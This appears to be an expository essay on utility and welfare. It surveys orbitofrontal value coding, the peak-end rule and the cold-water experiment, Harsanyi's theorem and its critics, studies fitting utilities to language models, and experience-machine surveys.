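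Hayden and Niv offer other explanations for the neural recordings. A more valuable option attracts more attention and makes an animal act more vigorously, and both affect activity in the same regions. Some orbitofrontal neurons fire more for better options, others fire less, and most show no relation to value. When an experiment has only three or four options, cells that identify the options could produce this pattern by chance, because some would happen to respond most to the best option and least to the worst.

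Hayden and Niv's more serious objection is that neurons' responses to a reward depend on the alternative. In a 1999 experiment, neurons responded weakly to reward B when the alternative was a better reward, A, but strongly when it was a worse reward, C. If the neurons encoded the value of B, their response should not change with the alternative. Hayden and Niv think it is simpler to suppose that the neurons encode the result of a comparison, which is a preference rather than a value.

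Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2007), in *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant*, found responses that stayed the same when the menu changed, though Hayden and Niv think that most findings point the other way. Adaptation may explain many of those other findings. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* presents evidence that monkeys' preferences stay the same when the range of offers changes, although the firing of offer value cells changes a good deal. Something later in the process must be correcting for the change in scale, just as one can read distances from maps of different scales by using the scale printed on each. Recordings from people with epilepsy, who stated what snacks were worth to them in an auction, suggest that signals that depend on context coexist with signals that do not. *Electrophysiological population dynamics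 reveal context dependencies during decision making* reports activity that rose with the value of the current snack at many sites, and activity at other orbitofrontal sites that also depended on the value of earlier snacks.

Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test. When a monkey first sees two familiar cues together, each signalling 0.1 ml of juice, its neurons should respond as they do to a single cue for 0.2 ml if they encode value. Cells that only identify familiar options would not be expected to respond this way. To Hayden and Niv's knowledge, nobody had run this test. A neuron that registered only the total volume of juice would also pass, so a version with two different juices would be more convincing. The bundles that Pastor-Bernier and colleagues used come closer to this, but their study tested whether values changed as the monkeys tired of a reward, not whether values add up.

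Even a neuron that passed might not satisfy Hayden and Niv, who point out that experimenters have no measure of value that is independent of preference. If a cell's activity always matches an animal's preferences, nobody can tell whether it carries value or preference, and if it doesn't always match them, it is unclear why anyone should call it value. They consider this problem insurmountable. It is hard to avoid while choices are the only other evidence. But a quantity that also explained how fast an animal learns, how hard it works and what surprises it would have a better claim to be real than one that explained only choices. Physicists improved their thermometers without an independent measure of temperature. Different measures of value often disagree, however, which is a difficulty for realists. For example, people may choose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one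 they rejected.

### Choosing without values

If brains don't compute values, they still have to learn what to do. Hayden and Niv suggest that animals learn action policies directly, meaning tendencies to take one action rather than another. Suppose four levers deliver 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. An animal that strengthens its tendency to take any action that turns out better than expected may end up always pressing the third lever, with tendencies of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It gets as much juice as possible, but these numbers don't show that the fourth lever is just as good or that the second is better than the first.

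They support this with an experiment in which people learnt which of two options was more likely to bring a reward, and which of two others was less likely to bring a punishment. Later, when choosing between the worse of the rewarding options and the better of the punishing ones, people tended to take the one that sometimes punished them, because they had got used to choosing it and had learnt to avoid the other. Someone comparing values on a common scale would have chosen the occasional reward. One could reply that people learnt values relative to each pair, but this would give up the idea of one scale for every context.

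Policy learning is less obviously suited to the monkeys that faced 12 new gambles. They had no history of rewards for those choices, although the cues were similar to ones they knew and they may have generalised from them. Both mechanisms could also exist in the same animal. This might help to explain why experiments that switch off the orbitofrontal cortex in rodents have given conflicting results:

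- Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, switched off the inner part of the region in rats, having already tried the outer part. Neither affected how they chose between goods. The method did work, because the same rats performed differently in a task where each reward took more effort than the last.
- Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, switched off the outer part in mice choosing between juices, and the rate at which the mice exchanged one juice for the other became erratic.
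- Gore, Hernandez and colleagues (2023), in *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making*, found that rats needed both a part of the orbitofrontal cortex and a connected region deeper in the brain to make economic choices.

The orbitofrontal cortex may matter mainly when an animal has to work out a value it has not learnt from experience. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, note that animals do not need it for simple choices between options whose values they have experienced directly. It may also help animals learn. In *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice*, rats performed a task designed to separate learning from choosing. The value signals supplied the expected reward to a learning process elsewhere in the brain, which compared it with the reward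 the rat received, but they did not directly drive the rats' choices. A realist could accept this result, since a quantity that shapes what an animal learns to prefer helps produce its preferences, though it would not be the quantity the animal consults when it chooses.

The evidence therefore supports the view that utility measures a real quantity inside the chooser, but only for some choices. Monkeys trading drops of juice seem to have internal quantities that behave much as utilities should, and altering those quantities changes what the monkeys choose. Nobody has shown that a similar quantity produces the cellist's preferences between orchestras, let alone the gardener's preference for trees on an island she will never see again. Any such signal in the gardener's brain would also depend on what she had learnt about the island, so the storm could not change it unless she learnt of it.

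### Utilities fitted to language models

Researchers have asked the same question about large language models, the programs behind AI chatbots. They can record every internal variable of a model and give it the same prompt thousands of times. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave models pairs of outcomes described in words and asked which they preferred. They asked each question with the options in both orders, then used the answers to fit a utility to each outcome.

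Their method treats the utility of an outcome as a bell curve with a mean and a spread, to allow for inconsistent answers. The probability that a model picks x over y is:

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Here μ is the mean utility, σ is the spread, and Φ converts the result into a probability. If the denominator is 1 for every pair, a model that picks x over y 84 per cent of the time puts the mean utility of x about 1 above that of y. If it also picks y over z 84 per cent of the time, x should be about 2 above z, and the model should pick x over z about 98 per cent of the time. If it did so only 60 per cent of the time, its answers would not fit a single scale. A good fit is therefore a real finding about the answers, like passing Afriat's test.

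Mazeika and colleagues found that a utility function fitted the choices of larger models better, and that these models had fewer circular preferences. The utilities fitted to lotteries were also closer to the average utility of their prizes in larger models. The researchers trained linear probes, simple formulas that predict the fitted utility of an outcome from a model's internal activity as it processes the description. The probes worked better in larger models. This is like finding neurons whose firing varies with value, and it has the same weakness, since information that a probe can extract may play no part in producing the answer. The researchers also retrained a model to change its utilities, but retraining alters many things at once, whereas the experiment with a weak current tried to isolate one internal quantity.

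*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that when survey questions are used to measure the cultural values of language models, the results vary greatly with the format of the question. A model's measured values on some issues were also a poor guide to its values on others. If changing the format changes the ranking, a utility function fitted to answers in one format partly reflects that format. Asking each question with the options in both orders removes the effect of order, but a forced choice may still produce a ranking between two options that the model would have called equal if allowed.

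People's preferences also depend on how the question is asked, as the gambles with mismatched prices show, so unstable answers do not prove that the chooser has no underlying quantity that utility measures. But they do make a good fit within one format too easy a test. A harder test would fit utilities in one format, use them to predict choices in another, and then alter the internal activity that the probe picked out to see whether choices change in both formats.

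## Does utility computed from choices measure how well off people are?

Even if some quantity in the brain produces a person's choices, a higher level of it need not mean that her life is going better. Economists still often treat utilities computed from choices as measures of welfare, for instance when they judge a new road by what people would pay for it. To do so, they have to infer what is good for each person from what she chooses, and then combine different people's numbers into one judgment for the whole group.

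### Decision utility and experienced utility

In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) gave separate names to two things that economists had called utility. **Decision utility** is the weight an outcome has in someone's decisions, and an observer infers it from choices. **Experienced utility** is how pleasant or unpleasant the outcome is to live through, which is what Bentham meant by utility.

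In their example, a man with severe amnesia owns two toasters. The left one shocks him when he takes out the toast, but he forgets this by the next morning, so he is indifferent between them. The toasters therefore have equal decision utility for him, even though their experienced utilities differ.

Economists left experienced utility out of their work because they thought that nobody could measure it and that nobody needed to, since rational people who want pleasant experiences will choose them. Kahneman and colleagues reply that psychologists measure loudness and warmth, which are also private experiences. They also describe a study of patients who had a colonoscopy (an examination of the bowel with a flexible tube) in a Toronto hospital. One group rated their discomfort every minute and later judged the whole procedure. For 53 other patients, an observer estimated the discomfort instead,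 and those estimates predicted the patients' later judgements about as well as the first group's ratings had predicted theirs.

The claim that rational people will choose the more pleasant experience depends on memory, because people can learn from experience only what they remember of it. When people remember an experience, they seem to give little weight to how long it lasted. Their later judgements of an unpleasant episode can be predicted fairly well by averaging the discomfort at its worst moment and at its end. In an early test, people judged episodes from a stranger's discomfort ratings, taken every five minutes, and thought the series 2, 5, 8 was much worse than 2, 5, 8, 4. The second series adds five minutes of discomfort to the first, which raises the sum of the ratings from 15 to 19 but lowers the average of the worst and last ratings from 8 to 6.

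### The cold-water experiment

Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, tested whether this rule could lead people to choose more pain for themselves. Each of 32 male students went through two trials, in random order:

- In the short trial, he held one hand in water at about 14°C for 60 seconds.
- In the long trial, he held the other hand in water at about 14°C for 60 seconds and then kept it there for another 30, while the experimenters slowly warmed the water to about 15°C.

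The students reported their discomfort throughout on a meter from 0 to 14. After 60 seconds the average was about 8.4 in both trials. During the extra 30 seconds it fell by 2.65 points, so the students were still uncomfortable, but less so. The experimenters then told each student that he would have to repeat one of the trials and could pick which.

Of the 32 participants, 22 chose the long trial, even though the short one involved less pain. Among the 21 whose discomfort had dropped by two points or more at the end, 17 chose the long trial, compared with 5 of the other 11. The rule predicts this pattern, since only the first group had a noticeably better ending to remember. When the experimenters repeated the study without the meter, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial.

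The students' choice of the long trial seems to be a mistake by their own standards. Most of them said that it had caused less discomfort overall, which was false. The 1997 article adds that when people compare descriptions of a long and a short trial side by side, they almost always pick the short one. Kahneman and colleagues doubt that the students chose the long trial because a better memory was worth 30 more seconds of cold water, since nothing the students said pointed to such an advantage. They also doubt that anyone would have kept his hand in the water if someone had offered him a dry towel after 60 seconds. Yet an economist who computed utilities from the students' choices would give the more painful trial the higher number.

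People also chose to hear ten seconds of an unpleasant noise followed by four quieter seconds of it, rather than the ten seconds alone, so the effect doesn't depend on cold water. *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022), a meta-analysis, found that the peak and the end had a large effect, which held up across the conditions examined and was stronger than the effect of duration. In a trial with 682 colonoscopy patients, doctors left the instrument in place about a minute longer for half of them, without telling them, and those patients judged the procedure less harshly. *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* discusses whether doctors should do this. Prolonging the procedure might be justified if patients then came back for examinations they needed, but the reason would be their later health, since the procedure itself hurt slightly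 more.

Kahneman and colleagues are cautious about generalizing the results. The episodes were short, the subjects had nothing to do but endure them, and none of the episodes mixed pleasure with pain. A student who chooses the worse of two cold-water trials may still choose well between careers.

### Adding up the moments of an experience

To say that the long trial was worse overall, one needs a way to get from moments to a total. Kahneman and colleagues call the pleasantness of a single moment its instant utility, and they derive the total from three axioms:

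1. Adding a neutral period, neither pleasant nor unpleasant, does not change the total.
2. Making any moment more pleasant never lowers the total.
3. Replacing one part of an experience with a part that has a higher total raises the total of the whole.

These hold if and only if there is a function *v*, with v(0) = 0, that never decreases as instant utility rises and ranks experiences by

total utility = ∫ v(instant utility at time *t*) dt

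The function *v* is needed because the reported numbers may show only an order and a neutral point. Durations can be used to work out how many times worse one level is than another. If one minute of discomfort at level 8 is exactly as bad as three minutes at level 4, then v(8) is three times v(4), although 8 is only twice 4. This gives a scale with meaningful ratios without using gambles.

The axioms imply that the order of the moments makes no difference. Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, sees philosophical problems with both this neutrality about time and the third axiom, which lets one evaluate each part separately. For example, a strenuous walk is less pleasant after a morning of tennis than after a morning at a desk. Kahneman and colleagues can handle this case, because the tennis lowers the walk's instant utility and the total reflects this. Their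 answer is less convincing against the view that a life that gets better is preferable to one that gets worse, even if both contain equally pleasant moments. Their theory is for cases where a separate value judgement has already made the quality of experience the relevant standard, and they don't claim that pleasure is all that matters.

### Choosing what one expects to be less happy

The students in the cold-water experiment misjudged which trial had been worse. People may also choose something while fully expecting that it will make them less happy. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, looked for such cases by asking 2,699 people about imaginary choices. One choice was between a job that paid $80,000 and left time for 7.5 hours of sleep a night and a job that paid $140,000 but left time for only 6. Most respondents said both which option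 they would choose and which would make them happier, or more satisfied with life. (Others answered only one of the questions, as a check that people weren't simply trying to be consistent.)

On average, the two answers matched 83 per cent of the time. The mismatches weren't random:

| Choice | Respondents | Happier with the first, would choose the second | Happier with the second, would choose the first |
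|---|---|---|---|
| More sleep or more income | Patients in a Denver waiting room | 12% | 1% |
| More sleep or more income | Cornell students | 23% | 1% |
| An interesting career or a practical one | Cornell students | 35% | 3% |
| An apple or an orange | Cornell students | 3% | 2% |

The figures for students exclude those who expected to be equally happy either way. In all seven scenarios that set money against something else, more people chose the money than expected it to make them happier. Expected happiness was still by far the best single predictor of choice, but a sense of purpose, control over one's life, family happiness and social status also helped explain people's choices.

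Psychologists have since asked 140 adults the two questions, five to ten days apart. The more someone had expected an option to add to their happiness, the more likely they were to choose it, whether they were told to follow their gut feeling or to think carefully.

The career answers are hard to dismiss as errors of memory or prediction, because the students expected to be less happy. They may have lacked the nerve to follow their interests. Or, as UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index* suggests, researchers may be misinterpreting what people want. If a good life includes purpose and a secure family as well as happiness, the students' choices could be a better guide to their well-being than their expected happiness. The survey doesn't show which explanation is right, and it didn't measure what people would really choose or how they would feel afterwards.

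### Harsanyi's theorem

Suppose we set these difficulties aside and assume that people always prefer what is better for them. A council that has to choose between two policies still needs some way to weigh one resident's gain against another's loss. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi argued that von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which come from preferences between lotteries, provide one. His Aggregation Theorem concerns a fixed group of people and an observer who ranks policies on behalf of all of them. It has three conditions:

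1. Each person's preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
2. So does the observer's ranking.
3. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the observer. If someone prefers the first and nobody prefers the second, the observer prefers the first. (This is the Pareto principle.)

The observer must then rank policies by a weighted sum of people's utilities, with positive weights.

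We can see why with two people, Rosa and Karl. Suppose the observer assigns a value of 3 to a policy that gives Rosa a utility of 1 and Karl 0, a value of 2 to one that gives Rosa 0 and Karl 1, and a value of 0 to one that gives both 0. The observer maximises expected utility, so she values a coin toss between the first two policies at 2.5. The toss gives Rosa and Karl an expected utility of 0.5 each. Both are therefore indifferent between the toss and any policy that gives each of them 0.5 for certain, so by the third condition the observer must value that policy at 2.5 too. This is 3 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.5, a weighted sum of their utilities. The same argument applies to every other mixture of these policies.

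Harsanyi had reached a similar result in 1953 by imagining an observer with an equal chance of being anyone in the society. According to Mongin and Pivato (2016), he claimed to have given the utilitarianism of Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick a modern foundation in preferences.

### The same gambles with different amounts of well-being

The economist Amartya Sen objected that the numbers in Harsanyi's sum need not be amounts of well-being, and John Weymark later stated the objection formally. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* notes that the philosopher John Broome calls it "the standard objection".

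Suppose the council can adopt policy A, which gives Rosa and Karl a utility of 0.5 each, or policy B, which gives Rosa 1 and Karl 0.1. Assume for now that the observer weights them equally. The last two rows of the table show each person's well-being if it equals the square root of their utility.

| | Rosa | Karl | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility under A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Utility under B | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
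| Well-being under A | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| Well-being under B | 1 | 0.32 | 1.32 |

B has the larger sum of utilities, but A has the larger sum of well-being. Rosa and Karl still choose between gambles by the average of the original utilities, so their preferences haven't changed. The square roots change only how we describe their attitude to risk. Rosa is indifferent between policy A and an even chance of utility 1 or 0. In terms of well-being, she is indifferent between a certain 0.71 and a gamble that averages 0.5, so she is fond of risk.

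Harsanyi's theorem still holds in this case, so the observer must prefer B. But she is now adding up the squares of people's well-being, which Bentham never proposed.

### Replies on Harsanyi's behalf

Harsanyi held that the risks people will take for something show how important it is to them. On this view, the cellist's utility of 0.7 for the local post means that, compared with having no post, it would benefit her 70 per cent as much as the national one. This is plausible if she cares only about the results, but less so if she finds gambling exciting or frightening, because her choices then also reflect how she feels about risk.

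A different defence starts from policies that involve no risk. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2016) consider whether an observer's ranking of such policies can be extended to lotteries without breaking the conditions of Harsanyi's theorem. An observer who adds up the square roots of people's utilities can't do this. Rosa and Karl are both indifferent between policy A and a coin toss that gives utility 1 to one of them and 0 to the other. But the sum of their well-being is 1.41 under A and only 1 whichever way the coin lands, so the observer prefers A and violates the Pareto principle. If well-being is the square root of utility, anyone who wants to maximise its sum must sometimes disregard what everybody affected thinks about a risk. She might accept this because she thinks Rosa and Karl are reckless with their own welfare. This is a real problem for the objection, but it doesn't show that utility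 and well-being are the same.

Greaves (2016), in *A Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism*, questions whether there is a further fact about well-being that utility could fail to match. Sen and Weymark assume that "well-being" already refers to a precise quantity, so that one can ask whether utility equals that quantity or its square. Greaves argues that the term does not, or at least did not, settle which of several quantities it refers to. Most people would agree that the local post is better for the cellist than no post and worse than the national one. But the ordinary meaning of "better for her" does not seem to determine whether the local post is 70 per cent of the way from no post to the national one or 84 per cent (the square root of 0.7). If it doesn't, Harsanyi could use gambles to make the term precise and would need no further justification.

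Greaves's reply is weakest when there is another way to measure well-being. If well-being is the quality of experience over time, then trade-offs between intensity and duration already fix its ratios, and we can test whether these match the ratios from gambles. A hedonist could find that Rosa does maximise the average square of her well-being. The reply works better for broader views of a good life, which also count purpose and family, because nobody has a second measure of well-being on those views.

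There is also a technical dispute about what the axioms establish. Weymark's *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005) describes the objection to Harsanyi that von Neumann–Morgenstern theory provides only an ordinal utility, while he needs a cardinal one. Any increasing function of expected utility ranks the lotteries in the same order, as the alternative formula for the cellist showed. Broome and Mathias Risse replied with an argument from measurement theory. Weymark concedes that their argument rightly draws attention to a feature of expected utility that he and Sen had ignored, but he doubts that it provides the normative support Harsanyi needs.

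Nebel (2023), in *The Sum of Well-Being*, asks what it would mean to add well-being. Laying rods end to end adds their lengths, and Nebel looks for a similarly natural way to join the things that have well-being. He considers joining stretches of time within a life, as Kahneman and colleagues do with episodes, and joining whole lives, lived side by side or one after another. On this approach, the council would have to say what "Rosa's life together with Karl's" means before claiming that policy A or B produces the larger total.

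The choice of quantity also matters to people who reject utilitarianism. Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more morally the worse off its recipient is. If the original utilities are amounts of well-being, then adding their square roots is a prioritarian rule, because the first tenth of a unit of well-being adds more to the sum than the last. The council would choose A under this rule, just as it would if well-being were the square root of utility and it added up well-being. Greaves (2015), in *Antiprioritarianism*, distinguishes between prioritarians who start from a primitive notion of well-being and those who start from von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, and argues that the intuition of "priority to the worse off" does not support the second kind.

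Mongin and Pivato put more weight on the problem that Harsanyi's theorems assume known probabilities and do not extend well to Savage's framework, in which people have their own credences. Suppose Rosa and Karl both want to stake the village hall on a football match, because each is sure of winning. The Pareto principle implies that the observer should let them, although at least one of them is wrong.

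### What a utility scale permits one to compare

Even if each person's utilities measure that person's well-being, the sum for policy B requires Rosa's units to be the same size as Karl's, and their answers don't fix a common unit. If we multiply Karl's utilities by 10, the sums become 5.5 for A and 2 for B, so the council's decision would depend on an arbitrary choice of unit.

Sen made this problem precise by asking what information a utility scale supplies. By information he meant the comparisons that the numbers permit, not bits or news about the state of the world. These comparisons can be of levels ("Karl is worse off than Rosa") or of differences ("Rosa gains more than Karl loses"), and can hold within one person's life or between people. In *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024) call the permitted comparisons the informational basis of utilities,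 and use this framework to define what an artificial government should maximise.

| Comparisons permitted | Changes of scale that preserve them | What the council can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Levels within each person | A different increasing function for each person | Rosa prefers B and Karl prefers A |
| Levels and differences within each person | A different unit and zero for each person | The same |
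| Levels between people | The same increasing function for everyone | The worse-off person has more under A |
| Differences between people | The same unit for everyone, but different zeros | Rosa gains 0.5 from B and Karl loses 0.4, so B has the larger sum |

Von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities belong in the second row. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that if a rule uses only the information in the first row, meets a few modest conditions, and covers at least three options, then one person is a dictator whose strict preferences always prevail. Sen showed in 1970 that adding the information in the second row does not avoid this result. Avoiding it under the same conditions requires some comparison of utility between people.

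The third row avoids the square-root objection. Karl under policy B is still the worst-off person in either policy after taking square roots of everyone's utilities, so a council that wants to help the worst off can choose A without deciding which of the two scales measures well-being. A utilitarian council has to decide, because it needs to compare differences in utility. *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* argues that Harsanyi's version requires a very large, and perhaps unattainable, amount of information. Its three weaker axioms don't assume expected utility, and they still let comparisons of individual welfare determine comparisons of social welfare. The council would still need a source for the individual comparisons.

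Harsanyi hoped to compare different people's well-being using what philosophers now call extended preferences, which rank whole situations, including the preferences of the person in them. One might ask, for example, whether someone would rather be Rosa under policy A, with Rosa's tastes, or Karl under policy B, with Karl's. Greaves and Lederman (2018), in *Extended preferences and interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, argue that such questions make better sense than critics have supposed, but still don't give people who equate well-being with satisfied preferences a promising way to make these comparisons.

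Kahneman and colleagues think that the neutral point between pleasant and unpleasant experiences is distinctive enough to support some comparisons between people, much as "neither hot nor cold" does for warmth. If Rosa is above that point and Karl is below it, Rosa is having the better time. But a shared zero does not establish a shared unit, so the council could not use it to decide whether Rosa's gain from policy B is larger than Karl's loss.

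## Can utility depend on states that the agent will never observe?

Experienced utility depends only on what someone lives through. The gardener will spend the same evenings on another continent whether her trees grow or a storm washes them away, so the storm cannot change her experienced utility. But the numbers in her decision table were for a large grove, a small grove and no trees, and she used them to decide where to plant. Either she was entitled to assign numbers to those outcomes, or she was actually ranking something else, such as her own peace of mind.

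### What a utility function may assign numbers to

Decision theory permits the gardener's numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Savage's outcomes as the good or bad happenings that ultimately affect and matter to the agent. These don't have to reach her, since Savage's examples of consequences in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) include the well-being of other people and the will of God. His axioms require her to rank acts consistently, but don't require the outcomes to be experiences. The prizes in von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries can likewise include trees on an island.

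In Richard Jeffrey's theory, which has no separate category of outcomes, any proposition can have a utility, including "I feel warm" and "There will be trees on the island in fifty years". A proposition's utility is the average of the utilities of the ways it could be true, weighted by how likely each would be if the proposition were true. For "I plant on the shore", the two ways are that a large grove grows and that no trees grow. Neither describes how the gardener will feel, and the weighted average of their utilities is 8, as before.

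The theory also allows someone to care only about her own experience. She gives the same utility to any two outcomes that would feel the same to her. The table compares her with two other possible gardeners.

| Outcome | Cares only about the trees | Cares only about her experience | Cares about both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trees, and she believes there are trees | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Trees, but she believes there are none | 10 | 0 | 8 |
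| No trees, but she believes there are trees | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| No trees, and she believes there are none | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each column could be the utility function of someone who obeys all the axioms. The three gardeners disagree only about the relative value of outcomes in which the gardener's belief is false. In ordinary choices, people expect to find out what they have achieved, so those choices may not show which gardener a person resembles.

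In *The Domain of Your Utility Function*, De Blanc (2009) argues against people who think that everyone must be like the gardener in the second column. They reason that the outside world can influence a decision only through the state of the decider's mind, so someone comparing outcomes can only compare the experiences she expects to have. On this view, if she says she would die to save other people, she must expect enough satisfaction in her last moments to outweigh the rest of her life. De Blanc doubts that anyone could feel that much satisfaction in so short a time.

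His main objection is that the argument confuses the mind in which the gardener does her calculation with the mind she imagines having in each possible future. Everything she uses in the calculation is in her present mind, but that mind can represent any feature of the future, such as how many people are alive or how many of them have ice cream. She can picture the shore in fifty years and count the trees without picturing herself there to see them.

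A commenter replied that agents only ever have sense data, so a utility function can only take sense data as its input. This is a fair account of how the gardener estimates the number of trees, but she can still value the trees themselves. Similarly, a doctor estimates a patient's temperature from the length of a column of mercury, but cares about more than the mercury. Even if one can translate a utility for trees into a utility for observations, it doesn't follow that the gardener values the observations instead.

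### Choices made before the ignorance begins

Whether people care about things they will never observe is an empirical question. Parents who buy life insurance give up holidays so that their children will have money after the parents die. That looks like a preference about an unobserved state. But the policy also gives the parents peace of mind while they are alive, and someone who cares only about experience could buy it for that reason alone.

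A commenter on de Blanc's post describes a better test, which separates what happens from what you believe happened. Your best friend is dying, and you can choose one of two pills. If you give your friend pill A, he recovers, but you will be convinced for the rest of your life that he died. If you take pill B yourself, he dies, but you will be convinced that he recovered and moved far away, and you will sometimes hallucinate pleasant conversations with him. Pill B gives you much better experiences, but the commenter expects people to choose pill A because they want their friend to be well.

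A defender of the experience-only view can say that you choose pill A because it feels good now to think of yourself as someone who would save a friend, and because betraying him would hurt too much. Suppose, then, that pill B also replaces your memory of the choice with a memory of having saved him. The pain of betrayal would last only until you swallowed the pill, and decades of contentment would follow. People often accept a few minutes of pain at the dentist for a much smaller benefit, so a moment of guilt is a poor explanation for why someone would still refuse the improved pill B.

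The guilt also needs explaining. In 1726 the bishop and philosopher Joseph Butler argued that many pleasures depend on a prior desire for something other than pleasure. Someone who didn't care whether the friend recovered would not be pleased by news of his recovery, or feel guilty about betraying him. The feelings that the defender appeals to are therefore some evidence of concern for the friend himself.

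Another commenter asked whether you would kill a stranger for $100 if someone then erased your memory of it and you could never find out. On the experience-only view, if there were no other consequences for you, you should accept any sum that would buy you some pleasure. One reader expected many acquaintances to accept for $100,000 but only a few for $1,000. If that guess is right, many of them put a price on a stranger's life, though a rather low one, even when they would never know they had taken it. As with the pills, these are guesses about imaginary choices, and others in the thread pointed out that people may answer to look good.

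### Nozick's machine

The best-known and most tested case of this kind comes from Nozick (1974). *The Experience Machine*, an excerpt from his book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, describes a machine that could give you any experience you wanted. You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, and it would feel exactly as if you were writing a great novel or making a friend. In a 1989 version, you would enter for life and not remember having done so. Nozick thought most people would refuse to enter, and philosophers have widely used the case against hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good for us in itself.

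Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, put Nozick's offer to 79 first-year students in marketing and philosophy, and 66 of them preferred reality. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, about a third of those who refused did not accept some part of the thought experiment, for example because they worried that the machine would break down.

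Adam Kolber suggested in 1994 also asking people to imagine that they were already in the machine. Felipe De Brigard put this version to American undergraduates in 2010, giving each description of their real life outside to about 24 students. If people turn down Nozick's offer because they value contact with reality, they should want to leave. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that slightly more than half wanted to leave when they knew nothing about their real life. Only 13 per cent did when it was life in a maximum-security prison, and half did when it was the life of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco.

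De Brigard concluded that people tend to keep the life they have been living, whether it is real or not. Psychologists call an unreasonable preference for leaving things as they are **status quo bias**. When De Brigard added to the scenario that life outside would be nothing like life so far, 59 per cent said they would stay in the machine.

But in De Brigard's cases the machine is the status quo, so the same bias would favour staying in it. Weijers therefore asked students to advise a stranger, Boris, who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Nearly all of his best experiences had been in the machine, and he now had to choose between the two permanently. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, gave 81 people a version in which Boris would be equally happy either way. Hindriks and Douven (2018) instead compared a machine with a pill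 that produces pleasant feelings but leaves people in contact with the world.

| Study | Choice | Share favouring the machine or pill |
|---|---|---|
| Weijers | Nozick's offer | 16% |
| Weijers | Boris, with a much more enjoyable life in the machine | 55% |
| Rowland | Boris, with an equally happy life in either | 10% |
| De Brigard | Staying in, knowing nothing about reality | 46% |
| De Brigard | Staying in, with prison as the alternative | 87% |
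| De Brigard | Staying in, with wealth in Monaco as the alternative | 50% |
| Hindriks and Douven | A machine | 29% |
| Hindriks and Douven | A pill | 53% |

Status quo bias can't account for the whole difference between Weijers's two results. *There's No Place Like Home* (Weijers 2019), a set of conference slides, divides the difference into three steps. Removing irrelevant factors from Nozick's story added 16 percentage points to the share in favour of the machine. Choosing for a stranger added another 12, and dividing the stranger's past life equally between machine and reality added the last 12. Only the third step was aimed solely at the status quo, although people may also be less attached to a stranger's present life than to their own.

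Even the 55 per cent figure leaves 45 per cent who thought Boris should give up a good deal of pleasure to live in reality. The majority need not think reality is worthless. Rowland points out that they may value both pleasure and reality but give more weight to pleasure, like the gardener who cares about both her trees and her peace of mind. This would explain why far more of De Brigard's students preferred the machine to prison than preferred it to Monaco.

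When Rowland made the pleasure equal, 73 of the 81 participants chose reality for Boris. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had either ticked the wrong box or thought that the machine would be safer or more pleasant. Rowland did not offer "it makes no difference", the answer a convinced hedonist would give, but only one of the 73 indicated in their explanation that they would have picked it. Because the pleasure was equal, someone who is almost sure that only pleasure matters could choose reality just in case, without giving up any pleasure. Rowland's result therefore shows that people give reality some weight, but not how much.

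The rise from 29 to 53 per cent with the pill fits two explanations. People may refuse the machine because it is strange, and a pill is more familiar than a tank. Or they may refuse it because it cuts them off from the world. A pill leaves their real friends and surroundings in place, so someone who values contact with reality has less reason to refuse the pill.

Basil Smith suggested in 2011 that De Brigard's students were showing reasonable attachment rather than bias, since they would lose particular people and places by leaving the machine. Weijers's slides report a test of how much relationships matter. Of 140 people, 42 per cent thought it would be best for them to enter a machine that simulated improved versions of everyone they liked. Among another 101 people, who read that their families and friends had already entered machines of their own and would be out of reach, 68 per cent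 favoured entering. Many of those who turned down the first offer may therefore have wanted to keep their real friends. But life outside would also be lonelier and less pleasant in the second version, so a hedonist would expect the same increase.

These experiments tested a claim about what is good for people, so researchers treated some answers as mistakes. Philosophers in another study refused the machine because they "cannot ignore" a husband and son, or other dependents. Their reason is a poor answer to which life would be better for oneself, but it is good evidence that people's preferences extend to things they will not perceive, since nobody inside the machine would notice a neglected son.

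De Brigard's explanation also gives little support to the view that people care only about their experiences. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) again attributes refusals to enter Nozick's experience machine to status quo bias and perhaps risk aversion. But a person who enters the machine forgets having done so, and would not miss the old life once inside. If people want to continue that life, they want something whose loss they would never experience. De Brigard could call this a habit of choosing rather than a real preference. His results would then weaken the evidence that people value reality, without showing that they value only experience.

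### Wanting something without benefiting from it

If the gardener's preference is about the trees themselves, the storm lowers her realised utility, but that doesn't settle whether the storm is bad for her.

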